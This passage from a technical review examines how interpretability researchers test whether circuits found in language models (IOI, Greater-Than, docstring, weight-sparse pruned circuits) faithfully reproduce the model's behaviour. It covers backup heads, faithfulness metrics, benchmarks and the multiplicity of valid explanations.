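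### Which backup heads compensate?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of each of the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small separately, with and without the name movers. A head's effect is the drop in the logit difference when they noise that head using a prompt with three unrelated names.

| Head | Behaviour in the intact model | Effect with name movers | Effect without them |
|---|---|---|---|
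| L10H10 | Resembles a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 |
| L10H1 | Resembles a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| L9H0 | Resembles a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| L10H6 | Resembles a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| L10H2 | Copies both names | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| L11H9 | Copies both names | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| L11H2 | Favours "John" | −0.359 | 0.237 |
| L9H7 | Attends to the second "John" | 0.336 | 0.364 |

Resembling a name mover is evidently a poor guide to whether a head will replace one. Three of the four heads that resemble name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are removed. The fourth, L11H2, goes from hurting the task to helping it, but the negative name mover L10H7 changes more, from −1.25 to +0.27.

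The two sets of results agree about the backups as a group but disagree about individual heads, which is why the table above seems to conflict with the account of eight backups stepping in. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, the average effect of removing one backup rose from 0.046 to 0.102 once the name movers were gone. In the table, the average rises from 0.056 to 0.19, with more than half of the increase coming from L11H2. L10H6, the one example Gong and colleagues describe in detail, is also the only head resembling a name mover whose effect clearly grows in the table.

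The three groups also used different replacement values. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, Gong and colleagues used zeros, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues used outputs from single three-name prompts. This difference probably explains little of the disagreement, because Gong and colleagues' AUC stayed between 0.941 and 0.974 when they switched from zeros to averages, resampled outputs or random noise. However, they took those other values from ordinary IOI prompts, and individual heads could change even if the ranking of the whole group stayed stable.

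The difference in what each group measured probably matters more. Wang and colleagues selected heads by the size of their direct effect after the knockout, not by how much it had grown, so they could have selected a head that wasn't compensating. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the total effect, which lets later heads respond to each removal. If L10H10 writes more of the right name after the name movers are removed, removing it too could cause other heads to compensate, leaving its total effect unchanged.

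Gong and colleagues' score measures change across the whole vocabulary. By this measure, less than 1% of each backup head's effect was on the difference between the two names, "Mary" and "John", so a head can score well without having a larger effect on the choice between them. Measuring every head's direct and total effects with the same replacement value would show how much of the disagreement is real. Until that is done, it is safer to say that the eight heads compensate as a group than that each of them does.

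### Does a backup belong in an account of the intact model?

Wang and colleagues think it does. An account of only one of two interchangeable circuits gets every output right. But if someone removes that circuit, the account predicts failure while the model carries on. They therefore require a circuit to be complete, meaning that it must keep matching the model when both lose the same heads. If F is the average logit difference, C the circuit and M the model, then

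|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every set K of heads in the circuit.

Gong and colleagues applied this test with the name movers as K. In a circuit without backups, the effect of removing the name movers differed from the effect in the model by 0.47. Adding the eight known backups reduced this error to 0.30, and adding the eight that their method ranked highest reduced it to 0.24.

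Completeness is the right standard for predicting the effects of an edit, but it is less obviously right for explaining how the intact model reached "Mary" on a particular prompt. A completely dormant head plays no part in producing that answer, so listing it as a cause would confuse what the model does with what it would do if damaged.

The backup heads in GPT-2 small, though, are already somewhat active in the intact model, where the eight together contribute 0.57 directly. Noising L9H7 does more damage (0.336) than noising the main name mover, L9H9 (0.294). Rushing and Nanda also report that backup heads sometimes move names in ordinary text with nothing removed, and that they start doing so on IOI prompts when given the residual stream that the name movers read. An account of the intact model should therefore include most of them because of what they already do there.

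Rushing and Nanda tentatively explain this with the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each layer updates the residual stream to improve the draft answer it holds. The first head able to do a job does it and writes a signal that the job is done. If that head is missing, the signal is too, so the next capable head does the job.

They acknowledge evidence that this account doesn't hold generally, since induction, previous-token and S-Inhibition heads don't seem to have such replacements. Gong and colleagues' results fit this exception, because removing the S-Inhibition heads caused a drop of 1.31 and removing the induction heads caused a drop of 1.34, compared with 0.28 for the name movers.

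There is more reason to include anti-erasure in the account, because the erasing happens even when no component is missing. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found a similar effect in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. In these models, each of the earlier layers tends to write partly in the opposite direction to the layer just before it. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of these neighbouring layers is about −0.2, so if both outputs are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. In three OLMo models, the pattern developed gradually during pretraining. When Patrawala and colleagues changed how strongly one layer contributed, the next layer's correction changed in response.

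If someone removes a layer from one of these models, part of the next layer's correction should disappear too, so the damage will look smaller than the removed layer's output would suggest. This would count as self-repair even though no backup component had compensated for the missing layer. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't have this pattern between neighbouring layers, so the best-studied case of self-repair comes from a model without the pattern, which may be a common source of self-repair in newer models.

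## Does a circuit run alone reproduce the model's behaviour on its task?

Most researchers test a circuit more simply than the completeness test does, by measuring only its output faithfulness.

### The faithfulness score

Wang and colleagues reported the gap between two average logit differences. Later work usually turns the comparison into a ratio. *MIB* (2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, defines the faithfulness of a circuit C as

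f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is an average score (such as the logit difference), G is the intact model, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. The formula gives 0 when the circuit's average score equals the fully ablated model's, and 1 when it equals the intact model's.

For the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, m(G) is 3.56 and m(C) is 3.10. If ablating everything leaves the two names equally likely, m(∅) is 0 and f is 3.10/3.56, or 0.87. The result changes if the replacement values make one name more likely. For example, if they come from prompts with Mary and John swapped, the fully ablated model gives the wrong name the same advantage that the intact model gives the right one, so m(∅) is −3.56. A circuit that still reached 3.10 would then have an f of (3.10 + 3.56) / (3.56 + 3.56) = 0.94.

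A score can exceed 1 when the circuit leaves out components that lower the logit difference, such as the negative name movers. If three components add 3, 2 and −1.5 to the logit difference, the model's total is 3.5. A circuit containing only the first two reaches 5, so its score f is 5/3.5, or 1.43. This is no closer a match to the model than a score of 0.57, since both are 0.43 away from 1, but it is easy to mistake for a better result.

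### Completeness and minimality

The whole model always has a faithfulness of exactly 1, so faithfulness alone cannot show that anyone has found a circuit. Wang and colleagues therefore also require completeness, which they test by removing the same heads from the circuit and the model, and minimality. Minimality requires every head v in the circuit to matter in at least one setting. For each v, there must be some set K of other heads in the circuit for which

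|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large, where F is the average logit difference.

Without the set K, minimality would exclude every component that has a spare copy, because removing either copy alone changes nothing. Once one copy has been removed as part of K, removing the other destroys the behaviour, so both belong in the circuit.

Both criteria involve too many sets to test them all, so researchers test only a selection. A circuit that passes may still fail on a set they didn't test.

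### Six choices behind one number

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, changed how researchers read these scores. They showed that a score depends heavily on how the experimenter disables the rest of the model, and identified six choices:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or neurons
- whether to ablate components, single connections or whole paths
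- which replacement value to use
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at those outside the circuit
- whether to remove information from a clean run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Miller and colleagues' main example is the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of connections (edges) but tested it by ablating whole heads (nodes). Ablating nodes leaves every connection between two circuit heads in place, even those outside the circuit. Ablating edges also cuts the connections outside the circuit, so it tests the stated hypothesis more directly. It gave substantially higher scores, with a median across prompts well over 100%. One plausible reason is that it cuts connections through which some of the circuit's heads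 inhibit others, though Miller and colleagues do not test this.

Ablating at every token position lowered the score. Taking replacement values from single prompts instead of averages lowered it too, although this difference was statistically clear only for nodes. Scores were higher when the prompt mentioned the subject's name first and when the average was taken over more prompts.

A circuit's score also depends on whether you average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so dividing the averages gives 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which gave lower scores on their circuit than dividing first.

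The example also shows how an average can hide poor matches on every prompt. Miller and colleagues found that scores for the middle half of the IOI prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Such extremes arise when the model's own logit difference, which is the ratio's denominator, is close to zero.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. In the Tracr model that computes the fraction of tokens that are x, one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every prompt, so the connection looks unnecessary when its value is replaced with one from another prompt. Setting the value to zero removes the positions and breaks the computation. Earlier researchers had graded three automatic search methods against the circuit needed under zero ablation, although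 the methods themselves used values from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues graded edge-based versions of the methods against the circuit needed when values come from other prompts, all three recovered it perfectly.

In recent work, a circuit's score still depends on the choice of replacement value. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 26 IOI heads and reported scores of 0.956 under mean ablation, 0.906 under optimal ablation and 0.644 under resample ablation. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, evaluates circuits on six criteria because relying on a single faithfulness measure can reverse the ranking of search methods.

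Researchers still use faithfulness scores as thresholds. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the smallest circuit whose faithfulness reaches 85%. It measures faithfulness by patching the values on the circuit's connections from a clean run into a corrupted one. The whole model computed those clean values, so they can include results computed outside the circuit, and a circuit may pass this test without doing the task alone.

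### The worst prompts

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which a circuit differs most from its model. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the model gives token i the probability p(i) and the circuit gives it q(i), this is

KL = Σ p(i) · log(p(i)/q(i))

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If the model gave one token a probability of 100%, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that token a probability of about 0.6%.

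Each of the three tasks had 1,000 clean prompts and 1,000 corrupted ones, and pairing every clean prompt with every corrupted one gave a million pairs. In the docstring task, a four-layer model without MLPs has to name the next argument in a Python function's documentation. The circuits for the other two tasks are from GPT-2 small.

| Task | Average KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
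| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The Greater-Than circuit matched the model most closely. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer was the same as the model's. The IOI circuit's worst cases often involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive on most prompts but become active on these. Their prompts used only eight objects, so there may be other failures of this kind.

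The docstring failures need a different interpretation. Seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted prompt, which had an argument called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even though it was not in the clean prompt. The ablated components had introduced the word from the corrupted prompt. This shows that components outside the circuit can affect the answer, but not that they do so when the intact model reads the clean prompt.

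The IOI test was also harsher than the usual one, because the corrupted prompts could change the object and place as well as the names. This probably explains some of the large average divergence. The maximum comes from the worst pair in the sample, and pairs outside the sample could diverge more. Random sampling is better suited to bounding a high percentile than the maximum. With 1,282 independent pairs, the sample's 96th percentile has a 95% chance of being at or above the true 95th percentile.

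### Three statistical tests

None of these scores comes with a pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, supply one by turning the ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the chance that the circuit outscores the model should be within 0.1 of one half.
- **Independence:** after the circuit has been removed, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the intact model's.
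- **Minimality:** removing any of the circuit's connections should matter more than removing one from a random path that the experimenter has added to it.

They applied the tests to six published circuits.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
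| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores the size of the difference. It would therefore fail a circuit that scored 1% too low on every prompt but pass one that scored far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest. Passing either of the first two tests means only that the test found no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often it would miss one.

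The circuits did much better when compared with random ones. Shi and colleagues found that the IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. The circuits had evidently captured something specific to their tasks, though their boundaries were imprecise. Removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections and 50% of the Greater-Than circuit's did not make either less faithful.

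Removing a circuit was a less reliable way to judge its quality. When activations were replaced with values from corrupted prompts, knocking out either of these two circuits did more damage than knocking out the whole model, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues later found for the IOI heads. This did not happen with zero ablation.

### The MIB benchmark

Faithfulness also depends on how large a circuit is. *MIB* therefore tests each search method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and summarises the curve of f against size k in two ways:

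CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's performance is above or below the model's, so 0 is best.

Suppose a method ranks connections at random, and f stays at 0 until the circuit contains half the model, then rises linearly to 1 when it contains the whole model. The area under the curve is 0.5 × 0.5, so CPR is 0.25 and CMD is 0.75. The benchmark's random circuits had CMDs of 0.68 to 0.75. Both measures give half their weight to circuits larger than half the model, which few people would call circuits.

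EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, was the best overall method in the original benchmark. On the IOI task, the version that perturbs the input had CMDs of 0.01 to 0.04 in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. On the harder of two sets of school science questions, its CMD in Llama was 0.22. Averaged over prompts, its circuits match the model closely at most circuit sizes on the simplest task, and less closely on harder ones.

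*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) currently leads the public leaderboard. It trains a ranking of components so that the highest-ranked ones favour the right answer as strongly as possible at every circuit size. Its average CPR is 5.6, against 1.95 for the second-placed method. A circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so these circuits favour the right answer several times more strongly than the model does.

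*Slaying the Hydra* adds up 1 − CMD over the benchmark's twelve combinations of model and task, so a perfect match to the model would score 12. Circuits released by Arora and colleagues scored 1.0, while circuits found with the paper's own method scored 9.1. A method can therefore lead the benchmark on CPR while finding circuits whose outputs are very unlike the model's.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that very high scores at some circuit sizes can offset low scores at others. They propose counting how often the circuit prefers the right answer, giving more weight to small circuits. This measure no longer rewards excessive confidence, but it still measures success at the task without comparing the circuit with the model.

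*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticises CMD for penalising methods that correctly identify components that lower the score, because including these components early makes f low. The criticism is fair when CMD is used to grade a ranking of components. But the penalty is appropriate when CMD is used to measure output faithfulness, since a circuit made of a few components that oppose the right answer does not behave like the whole model.

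### Consistency and specificity

A search on a different sample of prompts may also return a different circuit. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a team using EAP-IG that found some connections appeared to help on one sample and hurt on another from the same task. The team drew repeated samples from the training data and discarded connections whose estimated effect kept changing sign. This and two other changes to how the team selected connections lowered the CMD on the IOI task in GPT-2 small from 0.03 to 0.02. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, however, the CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for standard EAP-IG.

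*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measures two further properties of circuits on six tasks and five models with two to four billion parameters. A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur from prompt to prompt, and specific if it differs from the circuits for other tasks. For each prompt, the paper selects the highest-scoring 10% of the model's parts. The task's circuit contains every part selected on at least half of the prompts, and "reuse" is the average share of a prompt's selected parts that belong to the circuit.

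Median reuse under EAP-IG was 88.6% when circuits were made of attention heads and whole MLP layers, but 3.9% when they were made of individual neurons. The neuron circuits were also more specific to their tasks. With heads and MLP layers, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With neurons, removing a task's own circuit hurt performance far more than removing any other task's circuit.

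Much of the high reuse comes from MLP layers that appear in the circuit for almost any task, which makes it less impressive. In the two Gemma models, 93.5% and 98.5% of the parts in the EAP-IG circuits were MLP layers. Repeating the experiments with mean ablation led to the same conclusions, so the conclusions do not depend on setting whole layers to zero.

The search method affected which components were included in the circuit more than the task did. Among attention heads and MLP layers, the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, where 1 means identical. The circuits that EAP-IG and a second method, relevance patching, found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. Either at least one of the methods is poor at identifying the parts the model uses, or very different sets of parts can each account for the behaviour.

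Circuits can have poor specificity even without MLP layers. *Slaying the Hydra* ranked only attention heads in Qwen3-1.7B, and one version of EAP-IG still chose many of the same heads for different tasks. On four of five tasks, removing its circuits disrupted the intended task about as well as the best methods did. On three of the five, however, removal harmed the other tasks more, on average, than the intended one, giving a negative specificity score.

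### A circuit that outperforms its model

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* gives a detailed example of a circuit that performs better when run alone. Its prompts contain sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones, followed by a new sentence for the model to label. The score is the log-probability of the correct label minus the log-probability of the incorrect one.

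In Qwen3-4B, a first set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the intact model's margin, and a final set of 189 of the 1,152 heads exceeded it. For labels like "foo" and "bar", the margin rose from 0.55 in the intact model to about 1.44 with only the 189 heads. For rarer invented words, it rose from 1.14 to about 2.40. Keeping no heads gave margins of about −0.14 and 0.19 respectively, so f is about 2.3 in both cases. Random sets of heads did little or no better than keeping none.

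The removed heads must therefore have pushed the model away from the right answer on balance. Most of this effect came from the later layers. For the simpler labels, removing the unlisted heads in layers 20–27 and 28–35 raised the margin by 0.40 and 0.35, though the paper does not specify which figure belongs to which band. Removing those in the first 20 layers lowered it by 0.07.

Heads that lower the margin can still be useful. The circuit includes 24 "brake" heads, which write against the most recent label. Removing them raises the average margin by 1.39 but also biases the model towards that label. Some heads outside the circuit may make similar corrections, though the paper does not establish what they do.

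The paper calls the circuit complete within the layers where it operates, because almost nothing left out of it helps the model answer. The circuit is not complete in Wang and colleagues' sense, because it does not match the model. Using its 189 heads to predict the intact model's confidence would overestimate the margin by a factor of more than two. The match was closer in Llama-3.2-3B, where the corresponding circuit exceeded the intact margin by 0.03 on the simpler labels and 0.75 on the rarer ones.

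The circuit does not run entirely alone, because the experiment replaces other heads' outputs only at the last token, where the model gives its answer. The whole model runs as usual at every earlier position, so heads outside the circuit can still help process the labelled examples. The result also depends on the replacement values. When these were averages over ordinary text, an earlier version of the circuit did about as badly as random heads.

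### Matching the model's mistakes

A circuit that scores near 1 should, on average, favour the right answer about as strongly as the model does on more prompts of the same kind, if the replacement values outside the circuit stay the same. Its answers may still differ from the model's on individual prompts, especially those the model gets wrong.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often a circuit chose the same answer as its model, separately for the model's right and wrong answers. The circuit and model choose between two names on the IOI task and among 14 argument names on the docstring task. These results are for mean ablation.

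| Circuit | f | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, found by hand | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| IOI, found by EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Docstring, found by hand | 1.017 | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Docstring, found by EAP-IG | 0.651 | 65.6% | 69.4% |

The docstring circuit with the lowest faithfulness reproduces the largest share of the model's errors. On the IOI task, an average over all prompts barely reflects whether a circuit reproduces errors, because GPT-2 small made only 225 on one test set of 26,000 prompts. A circuit that always gave the right name would agree with the model on more than 99% of those prompts but reproduce none of its errors.

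Part of the gap could arise because the model tends to make errors by small margins, which a small change in the logits can reverse. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong answers that the model had given with similar confidence. This narrowed several of the gaps on science questions, but a gap remained for every IOI circuit in their main comparison.

They then searched for what the hand-found IOI circuit was missing. Adding 63 combinations of head and token position raised its agreement with the model from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts the model gets wrong, and lowered it by only 0.41 percentage points on those the model gets right. In one of the errors they traced, the added heads changed where the name movers attended, and the circuit's answer switched from the right name to the model's wrong one. The original circuit had left out heads that have little effect on average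 but determine many of the model's mistakes.

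## Can a circuit match the model's answers by a route the model does not use?

A circuit could reproduce all of a model's answers, including its mistakes, and still reach them by different steps. Checking the steps is hard in GPT-2 small, where a single attention head has nearly 200,000 weights. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models that are much easier to read because most of their weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

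### Weight-sparse transformers

These models are small transformers similar to GPT-2, trained on Python code. In an ordinary "dense" transformer, almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron reads from every dimension of the residual stream. After every training step, Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually lowered the number over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

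A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many other neurons, so the model has less opportunity to use superposition. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones.

The circuits in these models have much smaller parts than whole heads and MLPs. A node is one neuron, one entry in a head's query, key or value vector, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to a single dimension of the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight.

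### Learning which nodes to keep

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss, usually 0.15. At that loss, the right answer typically gets a probability of about 86%.

Their pruning method assigns each node a number between −1 and 1. It keeps the node if the number is positive and otherwise mean-ablates it, using its average over the training text. The resulting list of kept and dropped nodes is called a mask. The method leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the mask, to minimise

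task loss + λ · (number of nodes kept)

The constant λ sets how much a node must reduce the loss to be worth keeping. Ordinary gradient methods cannot directly choose which nodes to keep, because a tiny change in a node's number usually has no effect and occasionally switches the node on or off. The method treats this switch as a smooth curve when calculating gradients. At the end, it rescales and shifts the circuit's logits, though Gao and colleagues are unsure whether this step is principled.

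Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense model that predicted general Python code equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than the dense model's. These circuits are sufficient for their tasks by design. To test whether they are also necessary, they ablated only the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model intact, which severely damaged performance.

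### The circuit for closing a string

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, whether single or double. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. The head's query at the final token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies the mark's type to the final token.

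Suppose the product of query and key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at 20 other tokens. The opening mark then gets an attention weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 20), or 0.88. If the value is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head writes +0.88 or −0.88, and the sign determines the answer.

Gao and colleagues checked their descriptions of the nodes with activation patching, and they are confident that the model closes strings this way on these prompts. In another task, they used a bracket-counting circuit to correctly predict mistakes by the whole model. The quotation circuit isn't a separate module, because its two neurons, its key and its value have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them.

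They acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter standard, causal scrubbing, which requires that a supposedly irrelevant node can take any value it has on ordinary text without affecting the task. Mean ablation tests only one value. They think this failure matters little, because unusual activations should hurt performance much more often than they help. That is plausible for an ablation chosen without looking at the results, but pruning searches a huge number of possible ablations for one that gives the right answers, so it can find the rare cases where unusual activations help.

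### Bridges between sparse and dense models

Gao and colleagues also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse model alongside a series of "bridges" between the two. Before each attention layer and each MLP, one part of each bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another part translates them back.

Training penalises errors in the translated activations. It also uses hybrid runs, which begin in one model and finish in the other, and penalises differences between their outputs and the dense model's. Ideally, training would cover every mixture of dense and sparse layers, but even a four-layer model, with eight attention and MLP layers in total, has 256 mixtures, so the hybrid runs switch models only once.

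In a bridged pair of four-layer models, Gao and colleagues found a channel in the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark. They calculated how this channel would change if a double mark became a single one, translated the change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end with a colon had a weaker effect.

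These results suggest that the dense model represents the type of mark in a direction that corresponds to the sparse model's channel. They don't show that the dense model finds the opening mark in the same way, and Gao and colleagues call the work preliminary.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) avoid training a second model by approximating a dense model's weight matrix W as a product AB of two sparse matrices. They treat each column of A and the matching row of B as a unit. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5-27B, their circuits matched the scores of circuits from competing methods while using fewer connections. But these scores also come from mean-ablating units, so they show that a small circuit can do the task without establishing that the intact model does it that way.

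### Pruned circuits that work differently from the model

Jacob Drori tested the pruning method in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a LessWrong post based on work done in the Anthropic Fellows Program. Drori trained two-layer models on simple stories and pruned them on three tasks: choosing "he" or "she" after a name, a simplified IOI task, and deciding whether a sentence ends with a question mark.

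Gao and colleagues' main finding mostly held up. On the pronoun and IOI tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at the same loss. On the question task, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits looked interpretable, but several tests showed they did not work the way the intact model did.

One test used a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, so "when leo went to the woods" should continue with "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. Drori finds it somewhat reassuring that the real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, but there is no reason to expect a model trained on ordinary stories to contain a mechanism for the nonsense task.

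Such a circuit can arise when the nodes left out would have outweighed the ones kept. Suppose four nodes add 4, −3, 2 and −2 to answer A's score relative to answer B's, so A scores 1 higher in the model. In a circuit with only the second and third nodes, B scores 1 higher, even though each node contributes exactly what it does in the model. There are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes from a model with 10,000. A commenter on Drori's post describes the same problem in other work on pruning and suggests having an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to ablate.

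The circuit for the real pronoun task uses one attention head. In the intact model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. Pruning removed all the head's query and key nodes, so in the circuit it attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words. In the quotation example above, equal attention to all 21 tokens would shrink the head's output from 0.88 to about 0.05, but its sign would still be correct.

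Some nodes also changed roles:

| Task | Node in the pruned circuit | Same node in the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| IOI | At the last token, depends on the gender of the first name | At the last token, does not depend on it |
| Question marks | Negative on questions, near zero otherwise | Does not distinguish questions from other sentences |

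Anyone who labelled these nodes from their activations in the circuit would be wrong about what they do in the model.

### The same-gender test

In Drori's version of the IOI task, a prompt such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" should continue with "him". Every prompt used for pruning named one male and one female person, so two rules gave the right answer:

- choose the pronoun that matches the first name
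- choose the pronoun for the opposite gender to the second name

If the second person is also male, the first rule still gives "him", but the second rule gives "her". The intact model was right on 89% of opposite-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender ones, so it must mainly follow the first rule.

Drori ran the pruning method 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits that reached the target loss. Many of these gave almost no probability to the right pronoun on same-gender prompts, which means they followed the second rule.

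The pruning prompts could not distinguish the rules, so it isn't surprising that some circuits followed the wrong one. The model's lower accuracy on same-gender prompts might mean that it contains a weak version of the wrong rule, which pruning isolated. Still, these circuits predict the wrong answer on prompts that the model usually gets right. Which rule a circuit followed also depended on the random starting point, although the model was the same each time.

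### Normalisation and the choice of ablation

Pruning shrinks the residual stream, and normalisation scales it back up, which helps to explain why so few nodes are enough. When Drori froze the normalisation factors at their values in the intact model, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss.

However, freezing did not reliably fix the same-gender failures. It improved the results in a model with a residual stream of 3,072 dimensions and made them worse in one with 1,024. Drori tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task, then reused them in all 100 runs, so a lucky or unlucky choice could have affected every run.

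Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed but makes no such claim about sparse training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) provides separate evidence for sparse training. In sparse models, an automated method found explanations for up to 20–30% of the nonzero weights with a large effect on the loss, compared with 0–3% in dense models.

Gao and colleagues used mean ablation, but in the replication Drori switched to zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later suggested that mean ablation might have produced more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes even for the pronoun task. The results are therefore good evidence that learned masks can mislead, but they don't show that the quotation circuit is wrong.

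Mean ablation isn't always safer than zero ablation. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits by their faithfulness scores and by how often they gave the model's answer on new prompts. Among altered versions of the published Greater-Than circuit, the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score in 53.4% of pairs under zero ablation and 6.2% under mean ablation. But when they paired the published IOI circuit with altered versions, the worse one had the better score in 3.9% of pairs under zero ablation and 33.9% under mean ablation.

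Resample ablation had an error rate of only 4.4% in both comparisons, but it had an advantage because Geng and colleagues also used it to decide which circuit was worse. Even so, among circuits that four automatic search methods found in pretrained language models, it ranked the worse one higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs.

### Many explanations of one small network

Several explanations could remain even with a better ablation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could test a very large share of the possible explanations. One network computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

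They ran every possible circuit in this network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If we count everything above 0.3 as "on", the neuron computes OR, but if we count only values above 0.7, it computes AND. An interpretation was valid if each neuron's label followed consistently from the labels of the neurons feeding it. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

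They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold their intermediate results. Neurons counted as a match only if changing them affected the output exactly as changing the intermediate results would in the algorithm. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements, so even a perfect score on a causal test did not narrow the explanation to one algorithm.

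Some of these explanations probably differ only in an unimportant connection or in where a neuron's threshold lies, so the totals overstate the number of distinct accounts of how the network works. But the two algorithms really are different. The median number of circuit interpretations also rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five.

Large language models also have to do many things at once, which might leave fewer possible explanations for each. In the small networks, training on more logic gates reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four gates did not clearly reduce it further. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody can count the explanations in a language model this way, so we don't know whether size or the number of tasks matters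 more.

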